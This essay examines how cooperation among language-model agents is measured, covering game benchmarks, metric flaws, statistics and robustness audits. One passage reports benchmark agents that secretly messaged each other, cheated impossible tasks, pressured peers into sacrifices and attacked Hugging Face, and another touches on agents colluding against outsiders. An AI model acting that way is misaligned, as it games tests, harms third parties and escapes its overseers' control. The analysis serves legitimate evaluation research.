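The models themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on which one to use. A contract can remove the dilemma. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector gives the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns $3 - 2 = 1$ instead of the 2 points for cooperating, and cooperating against a defector earns $0 + 2 = 2$ instead of the 1 point for defecting. Even a completely selfish player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

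The models played in every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, a score of 0 is what players earn if everybody defects and 1 is what they earn if everybody cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen over 1,000 steps if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. They couldn't calculate this for reputation.

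| Rules | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified games | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' behaviour | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In the unmodified games, the newer models defected nearly every time. This doesn't show that they have an uncooperative disposition. Defecting earns the most points in those games, and the prompt asked for points, so a competent and obedient player would score close to zero on cooperation. The 0.801 under contracts isn't evidence of goodwill either. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by strategic reasoning, and Tewolde and colleagues describe their approach as "morality-agnostic". Their results do show that the rules strongly affect how much the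 models cooperate. They also proved that each mechanism can in theory sustain full cooperation among rational players, at least if the game is likely enough to continue, so theory alone would not have revealed the gap between 0.227 and 0.801.

Only GPT-4o still cooperated in the unmodified games, about half the time in most of them. Confusion explains this better than a cooperative disposition does. In some cases GPT-4o worked out which move would earn more and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It also often failed to use the mediator when doing so would have benefited everyone, itself included, whereas a cooperative player would have used it. The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is because the game is simple or because it appears so often in training data. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, so familiarity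 can't be ruled out.

The scores of individual models need even more care, because they measure what each model earned. In the unmodified games, GPT-4o had the lowest score, –0.132, because it cooperated and others took advantage. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, where it scored 0.557. A firm that picked the model with the highest individual score as the "most cooperative" would therefore be selecting for bargaining skill. The average over all models is a reasonable measure of how well the group did, because payments between players cancel out.

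### The wording, the co-players and the rest of the set-up

One extra sentence can be enough to make a model cooperate instead of defect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their decisions were to those of the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Even a selfish player might cooperate if the other player will almost certainly make the same choice, because cooperating then leads to mutual cooperation and defecting to mutual defection. Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is sound, but most of the models gave selfish reasons of this kind and rarely mentioned the common good.

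The results of the controls are harder to explain as good reasoning. Gemini and Claude also responded to the similarity score when it was random noise. Gemini, Grok and a Qwen model cooperated even when they were told only that a score existed but was currently unavailable. Claude cooperated in 70% of games at 80% similarity, but in none at higher similarity. Adding a sentence that carries no information is an easy test, and any study that attributes cooperation to something in the prompt should include it.

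A full story can have a larger effect. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on a public catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each scenario has the incentives of a well-known two-player game, and a response counts as correct if it leads to the highest total payoff for the two players. GPT-5.1 wrote and filtered the scenarios. As a check, two people classified 30 of them by game without seeing the payoffs, and agreed on 26.

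Across 15 models, the answers were correct in 61% of cases, ranging from 33% for a Qwen model to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. More capable models did not consistently do better, which is evidence against general ability as the explanation. Models cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, but defected about 91% of the time when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of correct answers by 10.6 percentage points across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, although a few models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly changed. The data don't show whether the answers to the stories or the answers to the bare payoffs better reflect the models' real disposition.

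Even two mechanisms with the same name may not be comparable. Contracts worked best in CoopEval, but in GT-HarmBench they raised the share of correct answers by only 3 percentage points, compared with 31 for a mediator. In CoopEval, the agents negotiated the contracts and the program enforced the payments, whereas GT-HarmBench added a description of an agreement to the story. This made outcomes worse in Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Models often drove straight on after reading that the other driver would swerve, and crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with an exchange of messages.

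The other players affect the score too. In CoopEval, the score for repetition rose from 0.587 to 0.992 when the mix of models changed, though the individual models stayed the same. Cobben and colleagues mostly had each model play against itself, and scores averaged 6 points lower when models were paired with other models.

A cooperation score therefore describes a particular combination of model, prompt, mechanism and co-players. CoopEval could establish that GPT-5.2 earned a payoff 76% of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation when it was told to maximise its own points, had access to a mediator and played with these particular co-players, but not that GPT-5.2 is cooperative in general. If the purchasing firm changes its agents' instructions or lets a supplier's agent into the warehouse system, the old score no longer applies.

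### Why an average can look healthy when a group collapses

A single number is convenient for a report to a board, and it's tempting to combine survival, earnings and equality into one. Kulshreshtha and colleagues do this with their System Health index:

$$H = 100 \times \frac{\hat m + \hat q + \hat g + (1-\hat e) + (1-\hat o)}{5}$$

The letters stand for survival time ($m$), survival rate ($q$), gain ($g$), inequality ($e$) and over-usage ($o$). A hat means the figure has been divided by its maximum, so it lies between 0 and 1.

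In a hypothetical example, Group A never collapses, but it is too cautious and earns only 40% of what it could. Group B earns 90% but collapses in three out of ten runs.

| Component | Group A | Group B | Points B gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival time | 1.00 | 0.95 | –1 |
| Survival rate | 1.00 | 0.70 | –6 |
| Gain | 0.40 | 0.90 | +10 |
| One minus inequality | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One minus over-usage | 0.95 | 0.90 | –1 |
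| **System Health** | **86** | **88** | **+2** |

Group B scores as healthier. Each component counts for a fifth of the index, so a 30% chance of ruin lowers the score by six points, and Group B's higher earnings add more than that. Survival time adds little further penalty, because a run that collapses in month ten of twelve still gets most of the credit. This may not matter in a fishing game, but six factories that share a warehouse would be accepting a 30% stoppage rate in exchange for more stock the rest of the time.

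More sophisticated averages don't solve the problem. The geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 82 for A and 87 for B. Using the lowest component as the score gives A 40, for its earnings, and B 70. Both formulas still treat a shortfall in income as the same kind of failure as a collapse. A better method is to set a minimum for each component in advance and compare only the groups that meet all of them. The purchasing firm already has one such minimum. It can't accept a stoppage rate of 5% or more, so it rejects B whatever B earns. It might then set a minimum for gain and reject A as well, whereas comparing averages would not lead it to reject both.

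The maximum used to scale each figure needs as much attention as the average. Kulshreshtha and colleagues identify it only by the symbol $x_{max}$. Dividing each figure by the larger of two values for the same model, one from its cooperative groups and one from its groups with an uncooperative member, reproduces all twelve published scores exactly. That gives each model its own maximum, so the index can't be used to compare models. With an uncooperative member, groups of Mistral-7B agents lasted one month and scored 40.0, while groups of GPT-5-mini agents lasted six months on average and scored 23.2. With common maxima of 12 months and 120 units of gain, they would score about 25 and 56. Mistral-7B's fully cooperative groups also lasted only one month and did not survive any run, yet they scored 64.0.

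Kulshreshtha and colleagues had three people review 30 simulation runs, and they found the intended uncooperative behaviour in 96.7% of them. This supports the claim that agents told to be greedy acted greedily, but it isn't evidence that the index measures the health of a group.

### When cooperation harms somebody

Even if a metric passes all these tests and measures cooperation, a high score would not show that the agents behave well, because people can cooperate to rob a bank. In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, the two suspects cooperate with each other by refusing to confess.

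Most metrics don't count effects on outsiders. GT-HarmBench, for example, adds up only the two players' payoffs. Suppose two agents bid in the same auctions and can either compete or hold back. With the payoffs from Akata and colleagues, each gets 8 if both hold back and 5 if both compete, so holding back is the cooperative choice and raises their total from 10 to 16. But if the seller loses 10 when they hold back, the total for all three parties is 6, and competition would have been better. Economists call this collusion, and it's a practical worry for pricing software as well as auctions. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanisms in CoopEval could support it. Evaluators can check for harm to outsiders by adding a party that has no move in the game and recording its payoff.

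Stable groups can also be unfair to their own members. One of the uncooperative agents that Kulshreshtha and colleagues designed announces that it will take 25 units every month and destroy the whole resource if anyone objects. In their simulations the other agents didn't simply submit, and the fishery scored only 20 on System Health. If they had submitted on a full lake, the bully would take 25 tons a month and the other three would share the remaining 25 sustainable tons. The lake would last all twelve months, and the group would get the maximum possible catch. System Health would be 95 if over-usage compares each catch with the threshold for the whole group. The inequality component would lower the score by five points, but no part of the index measures the threat the other three live under.

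Cobben and colleagues considered fairness when they chose their measure. Besides the sum of payoffs, they tried the payoff of the worse-off player, after the philosopher John Rawls, and a product that rewards both a high total and an even division. The three measures agreed on the best outcome in 90% of scenarios. They disagreed only in Chicken, where the sum is often as high when one player gives way as when both do. The measures agreed this often partly because all the games are symmetric. Neither player starts with more power, so the results are little evidence of how agents treat somebody weaker.

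The clearest example of AI agents cooperating against their users' wishes comes from outside the simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read this material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

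Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents assigned to them looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Several of the experiments they needed could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. Agents volunteered for these experiments, or let others persuade them, for the good of what they called the "collective". Some sought out agents with little budget left and pressured them to take part. As a result, a number of runs crashed or ended early, while the group got the information it wanted. One agent planned such an experiment but deleted its preparations after judging that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the others.

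These agents worked together to try to cheat on their test. They accepted losses so that others could gain, shared what they found, and developed rules for who was in charge of what and who could veto it. This behaviour closely fits the definition of a cooperative disposition, and the agents would have scored high on nearly any metric of cooperation within the group. Yet Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their tasks and unethical, and joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers".

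Listing rival explanations also helps in judging how selfless the sacrifices were. The agents may have given up less than it seems. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose, because it had already seen disqualifying information. In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), Or Rubin, who researches cooperation at Tel Aviv University, suggests three other explanations. Training may have made the models so agreeable that they give in to repeated requests. They may have picked up self-sacrifice from the human writing they learned from, or their training may have rewarded groups for reaching a shared goal. These explanations lead to different predictions. If agreeableness is the cause, for example, sacrifices should become rare when nobody asks for them.

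Critics raised a similar objection to an earlier study of agents that helped one another instead of following orders. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), what looked like loyalty may have been statistical mimicry of human social behaviour. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, thought it more robust to say that the models were "just doing weird things". The right explanation would help predict when such behaviour will return, but the intrusion at Hugging Face happened whichever explanation is right.

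Evaluators who claim that agents behave ethically have to identify everyone the agents can affect and measure what happens to each of them. The purchasing firm would want to know whether the smallest factory gets its share, whether the agents follow their instructions when a colleague asks them not to, and how their arrangements affect the supplier. These measures may conflict, and someone in the firm would then have to decide which matters most, because a simulation can't.

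### Measuring the components of cooperation

Some researchers in cooperative AI would stop using simulated dilemmas as the main way to evaluate agents. They argue that simple games don't resemble real situations closely enough, and that in complex games it's hard to tell cooperation from general reasoning ability. They propose instead measuring the properties that lead to cooperation or conflict, and they list 27. These include trustworthiness, which is the tendency to keep commitments even when doing so puts the agent at a disadvantage, and exploitability, which is how easily others can take advantage of the agent. The list also includes altruism, spite, the ability to predict what others will do, and the willingness to punish those who break a norm.

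The proposal calls for research into how each property affects what happens when agents interact, and for ways to measure how much of the property a given agent has. For the warehouse, the firm could test trustworthiness by having an agent promise to order no more than 100 chips, then sending it increasingly alarming warnings of late deliveries. The result would be the share of promises the agent keeps at each level of temptation. To test exploitability, the firm could have a scripted colleague ask for part of the agent's allocation, citing a string of invented emergencies, and record how many chips the agent gives away.

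The best argument for this approach is that it deals with rival explanations one at a time. An evaluator can test promise-keeping in dozens of unrelated situations, involving chips, appointments or passwords, so that no single story or famous game determines the result. Small tasks are also easier to disguise as ordinary work, so a model is less likely to notice the test. A model's score on the lake is hard to apply to anything else, but these results may carry over to new situations, because an agent that breaks its promises under slight pressure is a risk almost anywhere.

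There is also a strong case for direct scoring. People want to prevent bad outcomes, and outcomes depend on how agents react to one another. The proposers themselves note that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another. Tests of single ExploitGym agents might have found them helpful and easy to persuade, but it would have been hard to predict from those results that several hundred of them would attack a company. Direct scoring is also the natural way to compare rules. CoopEval kept the models the same and changed the mechanism, and contracts did much better than reputation. It's hard to see how anyone could have predicted that from a list of the models' properties.

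The proposers themselves say that their list isn't exhaustive and that many of the properties overlap. They don't know whether earlier results would become worthless if an important property turned out to be missing or badly defined, so they would keep simulations as a way to test predictions. The purchasing firm could measure trustworthiness and exploitability, use them to predict how often six such agents will empty the warehouse, and then run the simulation. If the prediction fails, either the measurements are wrong or something important is missing from the list. This seems a better use of the 50 runs than counting how many pass, though it takes more work and requires a theory of how the properties combine.

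The proposers also don't say which of the properties are desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it is used. Even trustworthiness isn't always desirable. Many of the ExploitGym agents kept their commitments to one another while breaking into somebody else's servers, so a test of trustworthiness has to specify what the agent promised and to whom.

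## Testing whether the result survives changes to the simulation

Even a well-chosen score can depend on a detail that nobody meant to test, such as whether the agents read their instructions as a paragraph or as a list. A robustness audit looks for such details. The order of the work matters, because each step relies on the ones before it:

1. Verify the code. Repeating a faulty simulation only repeats the fault.
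2. Repeat the unchanged simulation to learn how much its result varies by chance.
3. Vary the presentation, which means rewording or reformatting what the agents read without touching the rules or the incentives.
4. Vary the design, for example the number of agents or how far back they can remember.
5. Change the model.
6. Report which conclusions held, which did not, and what nobody tested.

If cooperation falls by ten percentage points after a rewording, an evaluator who skipped the second step can't tell whether the wording or chance caused the fall.

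### Verifying the code

The easiest check is a run whose outcome one can work out by hand. In the purchasing firm's simulation, six scripted agents that each order 100 chips a week should leave 860 chips in the warehouse after 13 weeks, because the stock starts at 600 and grows by 20 a week. If three of them order 150 instead, the first shortage should come in week five.

Error handling needs the same attention, because it can produce defections that no agent chose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Ye and colleagues, the program asks again when it can't read a model's answer, and plays "defect" if it can't read the second answer either. Suppose a model always tries to cooperate but one answer in ten stays unreadable. Its cooperation rate would be 90% at best, and lower if the other player retaliates. A new prompt that led to more malformed answers would then appear to make the model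 less cooperative. Ye and colleagues save every raw answer and flag the unreadable ones, so they can check for this. Anyone who uses such a fallback should report how often it was triggered in each condition.

Evaluators can also run a null condition, in which they leave out the supposed cause and see whether the effect still appears. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates a market in which AI companies compete on benchmarks, and examines whether keeping the tests private brings scores closer to what users experience. Private tests with altered scoring weights widened the gap between score and user satisfaction on three of 13 benchmarks in all ten runs with language models. In the null condition, the tests were private but kept their original weights, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs, roughly what coin tosses would give. The altered weights are therefore the likely cause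 of the consistent widening.

### How many runs are enough

In 30 runs of a ten-round game, an agent makes 300 decisions, but these contain much less information than 300 unrelated decisions would. Once two agents have started punishing each other, they will probably still be doing it in round ten. Survey statisticians correct for this with a standard formula. If there are $n$ decisions in total, $m$ in each run, and any two decisions in the same run have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent decisions is

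$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, this gives $300/(1 + 9 \times 0.8) = 300/8.2$, or about 37.

Treating decisions as independent when they are correlated can change a conclusion. Suppose that agents cooperate 45% of the time with one wording and 55% with another, in 30 runs each. If we treat all the decisions as independent, the p-value is about 0.014, which is significant by the usual 0.05 standard. If we account for the correlation, which leaves 37 effective decisions per wording, the p-value is about 0.39, so a difference at least this large would occur by chance about two times in five if the wording had no effect.

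Making games longer adds little information. If the correlation between decisions within a run stays at 0.8, the 3,000 decisions in 30 runs of 100 rounds are worth only about 37 independent ones, whereas 60 runs of ten rounds are worth about 73. The simplest solution is to compute one cooperation rate per run and compare those rates, as Ye and colleagues do.

Stability metrics have a different problem, because the event of interest may never happen in the sample. If none of $n$ independent runs collapses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collapse rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, by the same calculation as for the purchasing firm's 50 runs.

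| Runs, none of which collapsed | Highest collapse rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A study with 30 runs and no collapses is compatible with a system that collapses almost one time in ten. Showing that the collapse rate is below 1% takes 299 runs if none collapse and 473 if one does.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure of 299 for tests of whether a model produces harmful output. Kaur stresses that the calculation assumes roughly independent trials. Language models can easily violate this assumption when their output varies little. In some of Ye and colleagues' conditions, every run had the same result. If agents react to the same prompt in the same way every time, 299 runs provide about as much evidence as one, so the evaluator should vary the demand, the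 starting stock or the wording from run to run.

Kaur also shows that a well-chosen test can replace thousands of runs. Suppose that after a false report of late deliveries, agents inclined to hoard empty the warehouse in 90% of runs and restrained agents do so in 10%. A single run without a shortage is nine times as likely with restrained agents as with hoarders. Under normal demand, where hoarders might cause a shortage in 0.1% of runs and restrained agents in 0.05%, equally strong evidence would take about 4,400 runs, all without a shortage. The firm would have to estimate the two rates for the stress test first, perhaps by instructing some agents to hoard. The stress test also wouldn't measure how often shortages occur in a normal quarter.

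### What the GovSim reproduction confirmed

Curvo and colleagues reran the fishing version of GovSim with eight of the original models. They first had to repair the simulation because the published setup files did not work and some of the software it relied on was outdated. Piatti's team corrected the files after hearing from Curvo's team.

In the reproduction, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again sustained the lake's stock for all twelve months, while GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and four Llama models again depleted it within two. The reproduction also confirmed that it helps weaker models when agents are told that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. With this hint, GPT-3.5 lasted twelve months instead of one and Llama-3-8B lasted twelve instead of two, but both Llama 2 models still failed in the first month, as they had in the original study.

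Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time, so they did not test the pasture and factory versions or the largest open models. They left out the Claude models because access cost too much. They ran each condition only three times. If a model survives all three runs, its true collapse rate could still be as high as 63%, and comparing it with a model that survives none gives a p-value of 0.1 on Fisher's exact test. The agreement across all eight models is better evidence than any single comparison. It supports the division into models that usually pass and models that usually fail, but not the exact survival rates.

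A further experiment casts doubt on what the failures mean. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version of the fishing game, which they describe as mathematically equivalent, in which five housemates have to remove trash before it makes the house unlivable. Of the eleven models that played both versions, three lasted twelve months in every fishing run, while eight did so in every trash run. GPT-4o-mini lasted one month in the fishing game and twelve in the trash game.

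Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if they were averse to losses. A simpler explanation may be that the models carelessly name numbers that are too large, which would empty the lake in the fishing game but clean the house in the cleaning game. Under either explanation, a model's collapse in the fishing game does not show that it is incapable of cooperating.

### Changing what the agents read

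Much smaller changes can matter just as much. Ye and colleagues had models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. They told the models the number of rounds and gave them the persona of a strategic player who tries to maximise its long-term payoff and studies the opponent for weaknesses. They wrote this persona as a paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each condition 30 times.

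When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The difference was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a fuller paper from October, give nearly the same figures and add those for the table format:

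| Model | Paragraph to list | Paragraph to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | –75.2 points | –1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | –77.7 points | –14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | –35.7 points | –36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | –1.3 points | –7.7 points |

GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell from 98.2% to 23.0%, a drop that chance does not plausibly explain (95% confidence interval: 62 to 88 percentage points).

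The three texts also differ slightly in wording. The paragraph includes "while staying competitive" in its instruction to seek an advantage, whereas the list and the table have a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive". This difference can't explain the result for GPT-5.2, which still cooperated 97% of the time with the table. But Gemini cooperated as rarely with the table as with the list, so for Gemini the wording may matter more than the layout.

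Interaction between the agents can magnify or shrink such effects. When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies its opponent's last move, switching from paragraph to list changed its cooperation by 27 points on average. Against a copy of itself, the change was 75 points. DeepSeek's cooperation changed by 10 points against the programs but only 1 point against its copy. Testing a single agent therefore doesn't show how sensitive a group will be.

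Ye and colleagues also changed the description of the game to a moralised one, in which the choice was to "cooperate fairly" or to "exploit" the other person, with the same payoffs. In May they called the resulting rise in cooperation their most consistent pattern for this kind of change. In the October figures, however, the rise was large only in GPT-5.2, at 19.3 points. It was 2.2 points in DeepSeek, and the other two models showed no significant change.

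GPT-5.2's cooperation rate must have been 80.7% or less with the neutral wording, given how much it rose and that it can't exceed 100%. Yet the same paragraph persona had produced 98.2% in the persona experiment, apparently because that experiment described the game in different neutral words. Cooperation rates can thus differ by 17 points or more between two descriptions that could both pass for the default.

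Showing the game's past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation only slightly, by at most 6.2 points. The largest difference for Gemini was 13.8 points. This was not statistically significant, but 30 runs were too few to tell whether the format affects Gemini's cooperation.

### Changing the design and the model

Ye and colleagues compiled a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations) to help researchers find the choices that might matter. It lists five kinds of changes to the presentation and eight to the design. The design changes cover the individual agent, the rules of interaction, and the system as a whole. The examples in the right-hand column apply the checklist to the purchasing firm.

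| | What changes | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| **Presentation** | Format | Write the agents' role as a paragraph, list or table |
| | Order and placement of instructions | Put the ordering rules before or after the delivery report |
| | Wording | Write "shared stock" or "company inventory" |
| | Form of the history | Show past orders as a table or as sentences |
| | Sequence of the interaction | Change which agent speaks first |
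| **Design: agent** | Model and settings | Use a newer version of the model |
| | Role and goals | Give one factory an urgent order to fill |
| | Reasoning | Have agents plan before ordering, or not |
| | Memory | Show two past weeks or ten |
| **Design: interaction** | Rules of interaction | Allow private messages between agents |
| | Interventions | Send a warning when stock falls below 200 chips |
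| **Design: system** | Environment | Delay some deliveries |
| | Population | Simulate twelve factories instead of six |

Changing the mix of agents can reveal differences between models that otherwise look the same. In the GovSim reproduction, groups of five DeepSeek-V3 agents and groups of five GPT-4-turbo agents both survived every run with almost perfect efficiency. Curvo and colleagues then replaced one agent in each group with GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes at first. The DeepSeek groups still lasted twelve months, but the GPT-4-turbo groups lasted less than four months on average. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, only one run in three survived.

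Researchers also often choose the size of the payoffs without much thought. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the penalties in a Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This leaves the dilemma intact, since each player still does better by defecting whatever the other does. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round games in English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese, for a total of 36,000 decisions.

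All three models cooperated least when the penalties were smallest, but the size of the effect varied. The share of GPT-4o agents that seemed to follow a strategy of constant defection fell from about 49% at the lowest stakes to 21% at the highest, while in Mistral Large it changed by only a few percentage points. A standard model of evolution, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts the opposite, with constant defection taking over as the stakes rise. The results also varied by language. In French, cooperation depended more on the stakes than in any other language, while agents playing in Arabic and Chinese more often seemed to cooperate or defect regardless of what the other player did.

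In their significance tests, Huynh and colleagues treat the two agents in a game as independent, although the agents react to each other and their decisions are therefore correlated. They acknowledge this as a limitation. They also seem to count some agents more than once. The strategy classification was confident enough to use for 2,914 agents, but the tests' degrees of freedom imply about 3,830 observations, presumably because an agent whose moves fit two strategies enters the data twice. Ignoring positive correlation normally makes results look more certain than they are, although Huynh and colleagues call their estimates conservative. The effect of the stakes is probably still real, since it would remain significant with about a sixteenth of the observations.

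The number of models an evaluator should test depends on the claim. A claim about "AI agents" in general requires tests on several model families, because a study that used only DeepSeek would have missed the effect of the persona format almost entirely. The purchasing firm needs to test only the model it will deploy, and then each new version of that model.

Replacing the language models with simple rules can also be a useful test. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, rule-based companies produced changes in the same direction as language models on 12 of 13 benchmarks, so the result probably comes from the structure of the simulated market. This supports a claim about markets, but a similar finding would be a problem for a cooperation metric, because a score that stays the same whoever is playing doesn't measure anything about the players.

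### The audit card and its four verdicts

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers report all this on a Social Simulation Audit Card, which has five steps. They state the claim and the property that has to survive. They list the changes they will make, and judge for each whether it is relevant to the context, meaning that it corresponds to a real difference in the situation the claim is about. Before seeing any results, they fix the number of runs, the models and the criterion for survival. They then report the size and uncertainty of each effect, and give one of four verdicts:

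- **Robust:** the claim meets the criterion under every change tested, and the tests were broad and precise enough.
- **Scope-limited:** it holds only under some of the relevant conditions.
- **Implementation-sensitive:** an irrelevant choice, such as formatting, substantially changes the conclusion.
- **Inconclusive:** the tests were too few or too imprecise.

Ye and colleagues applied the card to the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in the ten-round game. They did not set a criterion in advance, so the version below adds one for illustration.

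| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate stably for ten rounds |
| Criterion | They cooperate in at least 90% of decisions in every condition |
| Persona format (irrelevant) | 98.2% with the paragraph, 23.0% with the list: fails |
| Description of the game (relevant) | At most 80.7% with the neutral wording: fails, so the claim would have to name the wording |
| Format of the history (irrelevant) | Differences of up to 6.2 points: needs the rate in each condition |
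| Not tested here | Longer games, larger groups, unknown number of rounds |
| Verdict | Implementation-sensitive |

The missing criterion affected the verdict on Ye and colleagues' second simulation, in which 100 users of a social network discuss AI regulation. The claim was that users form an echo chamber and mostly interact with people who share their views. In May, Ye and colleagues set the threshold at 50% of interactions. The share of interactions between like-minded users was 46% in the network where they had the fewest connections to one another and 54% in the other two, so Ye and colleagues judged the claim "scope-limited". The October paper gave the verdict "inconclusive" because nobody had specified what counts as an echo chamber.

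The card needs one adjustment when the agents represent AI systems instead of people. The format of a persona is irrelevant to a claim about human cooperation, because it doesn't correspond to anything about a person. But a purchasing agent reads its instructions in some format, and that format is part of the system the firm will deploy. If the agents cooperate only when their instructions are written as a paragraph, the firm can restrict its claim to that exact text, forbid changes to it, and repeat the audit whenever someone edits it. The firm would still have reason to worry, because a new employee might turn the instructions into a list without knowing that cooperation depends on the format.

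### Objections to robustness audits

Some researchers reply that every method is sensitive to its settings. Survey results depend on how the questions are worded, and the results of older simulations with simple rules depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues agree, but point out that other fields have routines for handling this sensitivity. Social scientists, for example, sometimes repeat an analysis under every defensible combination of choices and publish all the results.

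The objection would also be stronger if experts could guess which settings matter. It's hard to see how anyone could have predicted that GPT-5.2 would react to a list but not to a table. Even an audit's results may not hold in another study. In the May paper, the strength of GPT-5.2's echo chamber depended on how many posts users saw and not on how often they were active, but the opposite was true in Ye and colleagues' October paper.

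Cost is a more serious objection. Testing two alternatives for each of the 13 kinds of change in every possible combination would take $3^{13}$, or about 1.6 million, conditions. Changing one thing at a time takes only 27, including the original. At 30 runs per condition, that makes 810 runs, which would cost roughly $4,000 at GovSim's price of about five dollars a run. That is a small expense for the purchasing firm, which stands to lose $300,000 from one stoppage. However, changing one thing at a time would miss problems that appear only when two things change together.

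A small laboratory with several models to test may lack the resources for even that and have to audit only the riskiest choices. Ye and colleagues advise trying a wide range of alternatives for each of those choices, and call for shared collections of ready-made changes. In *Time to Close the Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) want the field to pause its expansion and agree on common benchmarks, open data and reproducible procedures, which would spread the work further.

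### Why a stable result may not apply to real use

A result can survive every change to the simulation without showing how the model would behave in deployment. For example, a purchasing agent might order 100 chips each week because it copies the number from its instructions. It would behave the same in every format, with any number of factories and after any warning, so the claim that it never over-orders would count as "robust". But the tests wouldn't show what it does in a week when its factory needs 140 chips. Similarly, DeepSeek's small reaction to the persona format is not in itself a good sign, because a model that always defects would be just as consistent.

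For example, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated with each other 98% of the time when given the paragraph and 97% when given the table. An evaluator who tested only copies would have concluded that the format doesn't matter, and more runs between copies would have made them more confident of this. But against the four simple programs, switching formats changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 59 percentage points. Against the program that always cooperates, agents given the table earned 2 points more per round than agents given the paragraph. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and exploiting it earns 5, so the paragraph agents must have cooperated nearly every time and the table agents exploited it nearly every time.

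## How simulations differ from deployed systems

GPT-5.2's reaction to a change of format depended on which partner it was playing with. When an agent is deployed, its partners change, and so does much else at the same time. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) lists five simplifications that make simulations feasible but limit their external validity. Researchers test one kind of agent by itself, offer it few tools and actions, use toy scenarios, end the simulation early, and give the agents tidy information. The guide, from Australia's Gradient Institute, covers organisations that control all the agents involved, as the purchasing firm does. Reid and colleagues say simulation may be the best tool available before deployment, but warn that its blind spots add up.

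### Six differences and how to check for them

Differences in instructions and tools are the easiest to remove. A simulated agent may get half a page of instructions, while the deployed one gets twenty pages, a memory of past orders and access to the ordering system. Reid and colleagues argue that new wording or one extra tool makes it a different agent, so the simulation may be testing an agent the firm will never deploy. The firm should write down both configurations, including access limits and monitoring, and compare them item by item. Where they differ, it can run the same scenarios with both and check whether the orders change.

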